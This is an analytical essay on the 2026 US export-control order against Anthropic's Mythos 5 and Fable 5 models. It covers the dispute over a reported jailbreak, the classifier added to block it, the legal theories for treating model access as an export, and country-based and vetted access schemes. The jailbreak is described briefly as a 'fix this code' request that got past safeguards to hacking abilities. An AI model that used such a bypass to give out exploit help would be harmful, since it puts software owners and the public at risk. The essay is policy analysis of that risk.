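By then Anthropic had added a new classifier to the product. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, and Anthropic says the few answers that slip through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, not others that may be found later. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish how much more often. According to the company, the Commerce Department's own testers tried both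 the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That complicates the official case for the order, because the old safeguards were in place when it was issued.

Besides early access for government testers, Anthropic promised to tell the government promptly about significant jailbreaks and to share its reports on attackers before publishing them. It also said it would set aside staff and computing power for joint research and have a team watch for reports of jailbreaks around the clock. The company presented these as its own commitments. Lutnick had already noted in his second letter that Anthropic would work with the government on standards and on releases of the two models.

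Foreign members of Glasswing did not get Mythos 5 back when the order ended. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that it had restored the model to a set of American organisations and was still working with the government to expand access to other partners, domestic and international. The next day it announced in a one-line update that access to both models was "now restored", without specifying for whom. The update log on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* mentions only American organisations in its entry on the end of the controls. None of these notices gives a date for the foreign partners, so they don't show how much longer those partners waited. No export rule blocked their access after 30 June, and any further delay came from Anthropic's consultations with officials or from its own caution.

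### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, set out the administration's side on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating the public model from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. The government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or take the model down, and Amodei refused. Sacks thought a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon was clearly serious.

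Other officials gave similar accounts. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes one who told Politico that officials had spent hours "begging them" to cooperate and had turned to export controls only when that failed. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's opening position was that the problem was not real and that it would do nothing.

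By Anthropic's account, there was little to fix. The company said in a statement on 12 June that the technique consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and repair any flaws, and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic also said that the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5.

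Over the next two weeks Anthropic gave the same problems to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all find the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Anthropic then tested whether eight models could reproduce the single exploit demonstration, and all of them did, including Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line of models.

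The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic measured what the Amazon researchers had got out of Fable 5, while Sacks worried about what someone else might get out of it with the same technique. Thezvi, who sides with Anthropic on the facts, likens the official argument to worrying about an escaped bear even though it has eaten only two flowers so far.

thezvi proposes an experiment that could settle this. Testers would attack real, unpatched software containing a flaw that Mythos can find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 can't. They wouldn't know where the flaw is. Some would use Fable 5 with the "fix this code" method, and others would use the weaker models. If the Fable users did better, the jailbreak would matter. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no abilities specific to Mythos, but its published evidence was the comparison on Amazon's own examples,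 which were too easy to show a difference.

The public evidence still favors Anthropic's side of the technical argument. Anthropic had a stake in the result of its retest, but Moussouris reached the same view, and CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* describes the abilities in the Amazon report as "by all accounts" not cutting-edge. Officials have called the jailbreak grave but have not published an example of anything it made possible.

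The administration's complaint about Anthropic's conduct is harder to dismiss. The company had warned for months that models of this class were dangerous, so officials who had received a report had reason to expect it to act before arguing. Even thezvi, who thinks there was no jailbreak, believes Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked.

Both accounts may be incomplete. Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials never raised this in the talks about Fable 5, and The Verge later traced the story to an incident from some weeks earlier. Together with the NSA's reported lobbying before the launch, this suggests that some officials already wanted controls and that the Amazon report gave them an opportunity to impose them.

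### The reported test on classified systems

Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the head of the NSA, General Joshua Rudd, had told him about a test of Mythos. According to Warner, the model needed only hours, rather than weeks, to break into "almost all of our classified systems". The Economist printed the remark on 14 June, two days after the order. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* then presented it as helping to explain the ban.

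This account comes from a senator recalling a general's briefing, and the NSA has published nothing that would let anyone check it. The Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* cites an unnamed American official who made a more modest claim, that Mythos identified certain flaws within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. Finding a flaw is much easier than exploiting it. It is also unclear which model the agency used. The reports refer to "Mythos" and to testing under Glasswing, whose members had only Mythos Preview until three days before the order.

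No official has publicly given the test as a reason for the order. The Next Web (2026) treats the test and the order as separate and attributes the shutdown to the dispute over the jailbreak. The test may well have frightened some of those who later supported the controls, since the NSA was reportedly one of the supporters. But a secret result that may have influenced some officials is very different from a trigger, which a company could read in advance and a court could check afterwards.

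### A recall in the form of a nationality limit

On the evening of 12 June, Amodei told Lutnick by phone that the order meant the company could not keep Fable 5 available. "That's the point," Lutnick replied, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. If the people who described the call remembered it correctly, the government wanted the model withdrawn and used a licence requirement for foreigners because that was the tool it had available.

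The episode is a poor test of nationality limits because nobody applied one. For two weeks, Anthropic served neither model to anyone, American or foreign. The episode therefore cannot show whether a provider can tell the two groups apart, how many excluded users would regain access, or whether attacks would decrease.

Much of the damage came from the lack of notice, which left Anthropic no time to separate Americans from foreigners. By 26 June the company and the government had a list of more than 100 approved organisations, so two weeks were enough to sort out access for a product with a few hundred institutional customers. A few weeks' notice would not have been enough to check the nationality of Fable 5's users, because Anthropic described that model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

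More warning for Anthropic would not have prevented other difficulties. American technology companies employ many foreigners, including people who build these models, and a strict nationality rule bars them from their own work. When Lutnick first relaxed the rule, he exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and of the listed organisations. The rule also covered the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, who had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and were looking for the kind of jailbreak that worried the US government.

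Those British testers were shut out because the order covered every country. A rule aimed at a few named adversaries would not have affected them. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the order was inconsistent with a presidential memorandum issued a week earlier. The memorandum directed that no company should be able to cut off an AI system on which American national security staff depend, but the government then made Anthropic cut off a system on which American allies depended.

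The order probably added little protection against China, the country that worried officials most. Anthropic already blocked access from inside China, so the order affected only Chinese users who lived elsewhere or had got around the block. If the retest is right, those users could have done everything in the Amazon report with Kimi K2.7. In that case, *h*, the earlier calculation's term for the monthly harm that attackers would do with open access, was close to zero for this jailbreak, and even a fully effective limit would have prevented little harm.

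Officials had no known standard to apply, which makes the case against the order stronger than if they had misapplied one. An executive order of 2 June had told federal agencies to set up a formal process for assessing models' hacking abilities, with a deadline in August. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the restrictions and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

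A rule that required both a high hacking score with safeguards off and a severe, unpatched jailbreak before restricting access would probably have left Fable 5 online. The underlying model would easily have met the first condition, but the Amazon technique would have scored low on capability gain, and a new classifier soon blocked it.

Within 18 days, the order had won the government a stronger filter, a promise of earlier access to new models and a company much more attentive to its concerns. But the pressure came from taking a product off the market, and an order to suspend Fable 5 for everyone would have applied the same pressure without mentioning nationality. Later in June, officials limited the release of GPT-5.6 just by asking OpenAI.

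## The law on treating model access as an export

A provider can usually refuse customers from any country it chooses, as Anthropic already did with China. A government needs a law to force it to, and Lutnick used export law in June 2026. But lawyers disagree about whether providing access to a model counts as an export, because a person who sends a prompt to a server in Virginia gets text back but never receives the model itself.

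### From the statute to a single prompt

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the Act through a long set of rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Suppose a programmer in Nairobi asks a model in Virginia to look for flaws in a payment system. The bureau can require a licence for that exchange only if all of these conditions hold:

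1. The exchange involves an item that the regulations cover. They cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the technical information needed to develop, make or use a covered item.
2. Something happens to the item that counts as an export. It might leave the United States, move from one foreign country to another, or change hands within a foreign country. A release to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, as a deemed export.
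3. A licence requirement applies. Most requirements come from a control list, which classifies items by their technical characteristics and sets different rules for different groups of countries. Others depend on who will use the item and for what.
4. No exception applies, such as the one for published material.

An is-informed letter can only add a licence requirement to something that is already an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chip equipment. Those letters named particular customers, mostly in China, who might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction, and a public rule often followed. Lutnick's letter instead covered every foreign person in the world.

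Lutnick demanded a licence for all four kinds of export, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). None of the four clearly covers answering a prompt, so on a narrow reading Anthropic could have kept serving the programmer in Nairobi without a licence.

Anthropic had little reason to test that reading. It was preparing to go public at a valuation above $900 billion, as News Times reports, and misjudging the law could have brought criminal charges. The company treated all use as covered, as Lutnick seems to have wanted. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the result as an unprecedented extension of export law to the "mere usage" of a model.

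In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) identifies three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, its answers, and any use of the running model. Each would support a different kind of limit on access by country.

### The weights

Sending a model's weights abroad is the clearest case of an export, because the weights are the technology itself. If Anthropic sent the weights of Mythos 5 to a data centre in Frankfurt, few lawyers would doubt that it had exported them.

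A country limit based on controlling weights would hardly affect customers, though, because the weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's servers. It would restrict where the provider can store its model and whom it can employ. As Rozenshtein points out, the people affected would be the provider's employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. The limit could therefore lock out some of the researchers best able to repair a faulty safeguard and, over time, make it harder for American companies to hire the foreign specialists they depend on.

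### The answers

The second theory treats individual answers as the export. Under the regulations, technology includes information necessary for the development or use of a controlled item, and these items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If a model explains how to build such a tool, the answer may be controlled technology. The provider has clearly released it, since the user can read it.

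This theory avoids the main difficulty with hosted models, but it covers much less than the June order did. For example, a model that helps someone in Nairobi translate a contract releases no controlled technology. Flaws that are already public, including some that the Amazon researchers worked with, would probably also fall under the exception for published material.

Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter named two models but did not identify individual outputs or the controlled items those outputs might help someone build. The department could reply that it had to block access to the models to stop dangerous answers, but those answers did not exist yet, and the bureau has previously said that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

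Rozenshtein argues that whether a complete ban could still be a reasonable precaution depends on how well the provider's filters stop controlled information from getting out. If they do so reliably, a ban would prevent little more, and the government's case is weaker. A court would then have to settle a technical dispute much like the one between Sacks and Anthropic.

The theory that a model's answers are exports would best support a rule against giving certain kinds of hacking help to users in certain countries. A provider could comply by applying stricter filters to those users instead of closing their accounts.

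### The running model

Only the third theory, that using the model is itself an export, would support a full country limit on API access. It is also the hardest to reconcile with what the bureau has said about cloud computing.

In January 2009 the bureau issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity over the internet was not subject to the regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. It took a similar view of hosted software, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that let foreigners use a program on its American server had not exported the program, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Offering access to a chatbot seems to fit that description fairly well.

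However, the condition about controlled technology could still let the government treat some exchanges with a model as exports. An ordinary hosted program, such as an accounting package, mostly returns users' own data in a new form, but a language model can produce technical information that the user never had. When it does, the exchange may fall outside the bureau's old assurance, though for the reason given by the answers theory. The bureau's opinions still protect the many exchanges in which the model reveals nothing controlled.

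The bureau also said in a 2016 rule, quoted in Harvard Law Review, that "merely seeing an item briefly" does not necessarily count as a release of technology, because the viewer may learn nothing about the underlying technology. A Fable user does not see the weights, architecture or source code.

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) presents the case for the government's side, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that an advanced AI model is just the kind of dual-use capability they are meant to govern. On this view, officials who learn of a dangerous jailbreak should stop access first and settle the technical merits later. This is a sensible argument for having such a power, but it doesn't show that Congress has granted it.

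A more specific argument is that if users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, giving them access may amount to releasing the technology. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can partly recover the source code from the object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. If the possibility of laborious extraction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make sharing a model's answers one.

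The comparison is limited because the exclusion concerns foreigners inside the United States, while sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. So the exclusion helps an engineer on a work visa in Boston more than the programmer in Nairobi. Her better argument is that she has received no code of any kind. Distillation takes a great many queries, so even if the distillation argument succeeded, it would justify limiting suspiciously heavy use more easily than banning a single question.

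A broad definition of release would make the exception for published material easier to claim. The regulations don't cover software that is widely available to the public, which gives Anthropic a plausible defence, according to Harvard Law Review. Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users, but its weights were secret, so the exception would not apply if the weights are the controlled item. If the government instead argues that letting people use a model is the same as releasing it, Anthropic can answer that it had released Fable 5 to almost everyone. This defence is far from certain, because Anthropic kept some countries out, and it would not apply to Mythos 5, which was never public.

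The existing regulations probably don't cover ordinary use of a hosted model. Rozenshtein calls the order's legal framework "facially plausible" but thinks it far from clear that remote use is an export. Harvard Law Review calls it a considerable stretch to treat a prompt and its answer as a release. The bureau could change its position on cloud services, but a confidential letter to one company is a poor way to do that, because nobody else can tell what the new position is.

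### The provisions Lutnick cited

The letter relied on two provisions, and commentators found both an odd fit. The first, section 744.22 of the regulations, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a military-intelligence service from one of a defined set of countries will use an item or obtain it by diversion.

Lutnick could defend a worldwide order under this section by arguing that a Chinese agency might get access through a customer in any country, but he would need evidence that such diversion was likely. The letter did not identify any military-intelligence use of the two models, and on 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked him for the factual basis of such a finding. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, they also asked whether other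 public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all against one standard.

Lutnick also relied on a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The House members noted that the section requires interagency consultation and public notice before the department identifies a technology as emerging. They asked whether he had met these requirements and, if not, what allowed him to skip them.

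Kessler testified in July that other agencies didn't need to review the order, but this only partly resolves the question. He was comparing is-informed letters with licence applications, and reviewing an application is a different procedure from designating an emerging technology. According to S&P Global, he also said that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does such assessments for the department.

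Sanctions law was another possible basis, with the advantage that the government wouldn't have had to show that a service is an export. The Treasury Department already uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to ban certain cloud-based services to Russia. But that Act bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and a language model's answers arguably qualify. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Harvard Law Review concludes that no single body of law clearly supports what Lutnick did.

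### A lawsuit without a reported ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds legal software, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was integral to its platform. The rule applied to foreigners, but Legion could complain about it because Anthropic had shut the model off for everybody.

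Legion argued that the order went beyond both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency powers act, and that Fable's outputs were protected informational materials. It asked the judge to cancel the order and indicated that it would seek an injunction against enforcement in the meantime, The Next Web reports. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after the filing.

There is no public report of a ruling in *Legion Legaltech v. United States*. The withdrawal restored Legion's access to the model it had sued over, and federal courts generally avoid deciding disputes that no longer have practical consequences. A judge might still hear such a case if the government seemed likely to repeat its conduct. No court has yet answered the central question of whether using a hosted model can be an export.

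### The 2025 rule on weights and country tiers

The government had already written a rule that combined a technical threshold with a list of countries. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export the weights of any closed-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The bureau used the amount of computation as a rough proxy for ability and said it would consider better measures as they became available, which could in principle have included a hacking test.

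The rule divided the world into three groups:

| Destination | Treatment of advanced closed weights |
|---|---|
| Eighteen partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Exempt from the licence requirement if the recipient met security conditions |
| Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and Macau | Licence required, with a presumption of refusal |
| Everywhere else | Licence required, with a presumption of refusal, except for sites of companies with headquarters in a partner country |

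The rules for chips also varied by country. Companies in the partner countries could generally buy the most advanced chips without a licence, while most other countries faced a cap on the total they could import. The strict rules for embargoed countries stayed in place.

The bureau included exemptions that would have avoided some of the problems that appeared in June 2026. It exempted foreign employees of companies with headquarters in the United States or a partner country, so Anthropic's foreign engineers could have kept working with the weights. It also exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, reasoning that nobody would steal a closed model if they could download a better one. The exemption for closed models had roughly the same effect as a trigger based on gain.

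The rule did not restrict API access. The bureau wrote that people around the world could continue to use advanced models through applications and APIs with "no new restrictions". It presented this as an advantage, since foreigners would get the benefits of the models while the weights stayed in secure places. Seventeen months later, Lutnick treated the same kind of access as requiring a licence. The earlier statement can be read as a policy choice that left the government free to act later, but it fits poorly with the idea that serving a foreign user had been an export all along.

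The Trump administration never enforced the rule. In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, it announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, though many writers date the rule's end to that announcement. CustomsMobile's copy, last checked in August 2026, still contains the conditions for approved data-centre operators, including a line that leaves them free to offer API access to AI models. In November 2026 the bureau formally removed most of the rule, including the control-list entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

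With that entry gone, the control list has nothing a test-based limit could build on. The department would have to write a new entry or keep sending letters to individual companies.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The rule that removed the weights entry took effect on 19 November 2026 and mainly addressed remote access to advanced chips, not to models. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips had been renting time on them in other countries. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule is meant to close off remote arrangements through data centres in third countries.

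Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them abroad, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, such as a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Dubai.

The bureau counts computing power in total processing performance, a measure of how fast a chip calculates, and set the threshold at 12 million. That equals 2,500 chips that score 4,800 each, or fewer faster chips. A score of 4,800 puts a chip in the most tightly controlled class under the 2025 rule. An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work across several linked data centres. Operators that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.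 The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States.

The rule controls computing power and applies when a company exports or transfers chips abroad. It does not require a licence to let someone use an AI model, so it does not cover a model running on chips in Virginia, whether the user is a programmer in Nairobi or an individual in Shanghai who manages to access an American chatbot.

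Morrison Foerster summarises the control as covering computing power provided "to or for" the listed companies. If a data centre in Malaysia used thousands of chips to run an American model for one very large Chinese customer, the bureau could argue that it was providing computing power for that customer. That argument would apply only to enormous users, regardless of how well the model could hack.

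The rule shows that the bureau can regulate remote access openly, with a numerical threshold, a definition of who counts as foreign and 60 days for public comment. Wiley reads it as substantially narrowing the old exemption for cloud computing, but not completely reversing it. The bureau did this by controlling the chips, which plainly are exports, according to how their owners would use them, rather than by declaring that renting a chip exports it. A similar rule for hosted models would be harder to write, because an American company that runs its model in the United States doesn't have to ship anything.

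### What Congress has considered

The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreign remote access to controlled American technology. The House passed it in January 2026, and there is no public sign that the Senate has passed it. Rozenshtein takes the bill as evidence that existing law does not cover such access, since otherwise the House would not have needed to pass it.

Other lawmakers seem to have made the same assumption two weeks after Lutnick's letter. On 26 June, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer complained that China could dodge export controls on chips by "simply renting what they can't buy", according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The legal gap for models is similar. Neither bill proves what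 the 2018 Act means, because courts interpret a statute mainly from its own text, and Congress sometimes passes laws just to remove doubt.

The Remote Access Security Act, if it became law, would probably not limit access by country on its own. It would treat remote access to already controlled technology as an export, but the control list no longer has an entry for model weights. The Commerce Department would still have to add one, set the test result at which it applies to a model, and decide which countries would require a licence. This is ordinary work for the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, whose control list already pairs technical thresholds with groups of countries.

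### The voluntary review framework

The administration's official policy on new models relies instead on voluntary cooperation. In his executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to set up a framework under which developers could choose to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Officials would also help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The government would learn about a model's hacking ability before the public could use it, and could ask the company to stagger the release.

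By late July the White House was reportedly close to a final framework for reviewing frontier models. Questions remained about how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was really voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*).

Kessler's testimony suggests that this is only partly true. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the process in the order. The obvious tool is another "is informed" letter. Such a letter may not survive a court challenge, but most companies would probably rather share a model early than lose it for weeks while a judge decides.

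## Choosing whom to admit: by country, by ownership or by vetting

Suppose Congress gave the Commerce Department clear authority over the use of hosted models, and a model then crossed the threshold. Officials would still have to decide which customers belong to a listed country, and whether belonging to one is a good enough sign of danger to justify refusing them. Premise 2 of the case for country limits assumes that it is. The AI companies already face the same choice. They refuse all customers from a few countries and review each application from other customers who want advanced hacking help.

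### Five ways to belong to a country

Citizenship is legal membership of a state. People keep it when they emigrate, and some are citizens of two states. Residence is where a person lives, and present location is where they are when they send a request. A company's place of incorporation is the country under whose law it exists, and its ultimate owner is whoever is at the top of its chain of shareholders. These can all involve different countries.

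Take a short list of barred countries: China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Anthropic was already refusing companies in all four by September 2025, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Now consider six users:

- a Chinese citizen on a work visa who does research at a laboratory in Chicago
- an American citizen whom an Ohio manufacturer has posted to Beijing
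- the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese software firm
- the security team of a hospital in Hamburg
- a programmer in London who has held British and Iranian citizenship since birth and works for a British bank
- an American in Florida who breaks into companies and extorts money from them

For people with jobs, the last two columns of the table go by the employer.

| User | Citizenship | Residence | Present location | Incorporation | Ultimate ownership |
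|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese researcher in Chicago | Out | In | In | In | In |
| American in Beijing | In | Out | Out | In | In |
| Singapore subsidiary | Depends on the employee | In | In | In | Out |
| Hamburg hospital | In | In | In | In | In |
| British-Iranian programmer | Unclear | In | In | In | In |
| Extortionist in Florida | In | In | In | In | In |

A citizenship rule wrongly excludes the researcher in Chicago, who may have helped build the model. It also lets the Singapore firm's Singaporean employees use the model for its Chinese owner while barring their Chinese colleagues from doing the same. The rule also needs a way to classify dual nationals. American export rules use a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, which gives a clear answer for an Iranian who later became British but not for someone who has held both citizenships since birth.

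The American in Beijing gets no access under either a residence rule or a location rule. This may be right, because he has to obey Chinese law while he is there, and the police can search his laptop. A location rule, unlike a residence rule, changes people's access when they travel. A security engineer from the Hamburg hospital would lose access during a conference in Shanghai, and a Chinese intelligence officer would gain it while on assignment in Hamburg.

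Place of incorporation is the weakest of the five tests, since a Chinese firm can pass it by registering a subsidiary abroad. An ownership rule would block those subsidiaries, but it would also block companies that few people think of as Chinese. Volvo Cars, for instance, is a Swedish carmaker with a Chinese majority owner, so its security staff in Gothenburg would not have access.

Every rule admits both the Hamburg hospital and the extortionist, but the hospital is admitted only because the list of barred countries is short. If the list covered all foreign countries, as the June 2026 order did, every rule would exclude the hospital and still admit the extortionist.

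### Why country might be a sign of danger

A government can put pressure on its companies that no contract with an AI provider can override. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that firms under Chinese control can face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer.

The argument is particularly strong for a model that finds software flaws. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. A Chinese router company could use Mythos only to repair its own routers and still tell the state about new flaws, often before customers had installed the repairs.

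Some states also shelter attackers. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens, so a provider that identifies a criminal who is a Russian in Moscow can do little except close the account. An extortionist in Florida risks prison if the provider knows his name and keeps his records.

Vetting can fail against attackers who work for a state. An intelligence service can set up a legally registered company and staff it with people who have genuine passports and clean records. A provider that checks the company's papers is relying on the honesty of the state that issued them, and more careful checking won't fix that. This seems to me the best reason for treating some countries differently.

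These arguments are strongest for companies headquartered in a listed country, weaker for people who live in one, and weakest for emigrants like the researcher in Chicago. A foreign government might still threaten her relatives, but she and her employer are under American law.

### Harmless majorities and domestic criminals

Almost everyone in a listed country is harmless, and most attackers may be elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that a model would have 10 million users in the listed countries, of whom 1 in 10,000 is an attacker, and 500 million users elsewhere, of whom 1 in 100,000 is an attacker. A user from a listed country is then ten times as likely to be an attacker. But a limit on those countries would refuse only 1,000 of the 6,000 attackers, along with 9,999 harmless people for each attacker refused.

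If the average attacker from a listed country does ten times as much damage as one from elsewhere, the listed countries account for two-thirds of the harm, even though most attackers live elsewhere. Premise 2 can therefore still hold, because *s* in the earlier calculation is a share of harm. Whether the premise holds depends mainly on whether the worst attacks come from the listed countries.

There is some evidence that they do. Anthropic attributed the 2025 espionage campaign to a Chinese state group. That February, the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

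The evidence for a short list is much weaker when it comes to ordinary profit-driven crime. The World Cybercrime Index, which Miranda Bruce and colleagues published in 2024, ranks countries by how experts rated them as sources of such crime. Russia came first, followed by Ukraine, China, the United States, Nigeria, Romania and North Korea. A limit on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea would have missed four of these seven. The index leaves out espionage, and the experts answered in 2021, so the order may have changed. The extortionist in Florida is also plausible. In November 2024 American prosecutors charged four Americans and a Briton with tricking employees into revealing passwords, then stealing company data and millions of dollars in cryptocurrency.

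Over time, AI may make a user's country a worse guide to whom to admit. A good intelligence service could break into well-defended networks before 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a capable model lets fairly unsophisticated people run attacks that once needed teams of experienced operators. If those people gain the most from new models, more of the added harm will come from ordinary criminals, who live in every country.

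The 2025 espionage campaign supports both sides. It shows that a state on the list had the motive and skill to misuse an American model. But the attackers used Anthropic's service, which was already closed to China, so the limit did not keep them out. In the earlier calculation, this evidence raises *s* and lowers *e*, the fraction of the harm that checks prevent.

I think premise 2 holds only for a few states, and only if the aim is to slow down their intelligence services rather than to reduce cybercrime in general.

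### The companies' own country rules

Anthropic's terms of service have long prohibited use in certain regions. In September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to companies controlled from those regions, wherever they operate, including any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered there. It explained that Chinese companies had kept using its models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, and that they might also use distillation to improve their own models.

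Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's decision the first by an American AI company to limit sales to China. Dawn notes that OpenAI's products were already unavailable there, so Anthropic's new step was refusing to serve Chinese-owned companies in other countries.

Indirect ownership can be hard to count. Suppose a Chinese parent owns 60 per cent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60 per cent of an engineering firm in Stuttgart. Multiplying the shares gives the parent 36 per cent of the Stuttgart firm, which is less than a majority. But the parent controls the holding company, which controls the engineering firm. Anthropic's ban applies to control, including majority ownership, so it probably covers the Stuttgart firm. A government rule would have to specify how to count indirect ownership, because the method would determine whether the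 firm's few hundred engineers keep access to the models.

Anthropic's rule applies to every Claude model regardless of its hacking ability, because hacking is only one of the concerns behind it. For China, the company's policy therefore already goes further than the proposal would. A law would make the policy binding and extend it to competitors, but it would exclude few additional Anthropic customers unless the government listed more countries.

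### From Project Glasswing to open applications

Vetting decides access user by user. Anthropic's first version, Project Glasswing, selected organisations mainly by importance. For the June 2026 expansion, the company chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements before getting access.

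The new members came from more than 15 countries. Catenaa, a minor news site, lists Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland among them. The Hamburg hospital would have had little chance of being admitted, because an attack on it would affect thousands of people rather than 100 million. Glasswing had about 200 members, while Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would likely need the most advanced tools.

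Nationality mattered even after the export controls ended. *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (The News International, 2026) reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which had lost access in June, had Mythos 5 by 10 September. The next version, Mythos 5.1, was at first open only to some vetted American organisations, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026).

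On 6 October Anthropic replaced this hand-picked membership with open applications. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access, and the help page Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
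| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The requirements are stricter for higher levels of access. Applicants for Defense Access complete an identity check, describe their work and confirm basic account security. Firms applying for Red Team Access also need background checks on staff and evidence that they do red-team testing. This evidence can be recent credit for a flaw listed in CVE, a public catalogue of known software flaws. A small firm without such proof can instead show a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent contract, report or client reference.

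At every level, Anthropic still prohibits extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data. By default it stores participants' data to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

The company's regional and ownership rules still apply, even though these terms name no countries. The Singapore subsidiary and the American in Beijing are therefore still excluded. The researcher in Chicago can get access through her laboratory, and the London programmer can get it through the bank. The Hamburg hospital can apply for Defense Access and may get an answer within two days.

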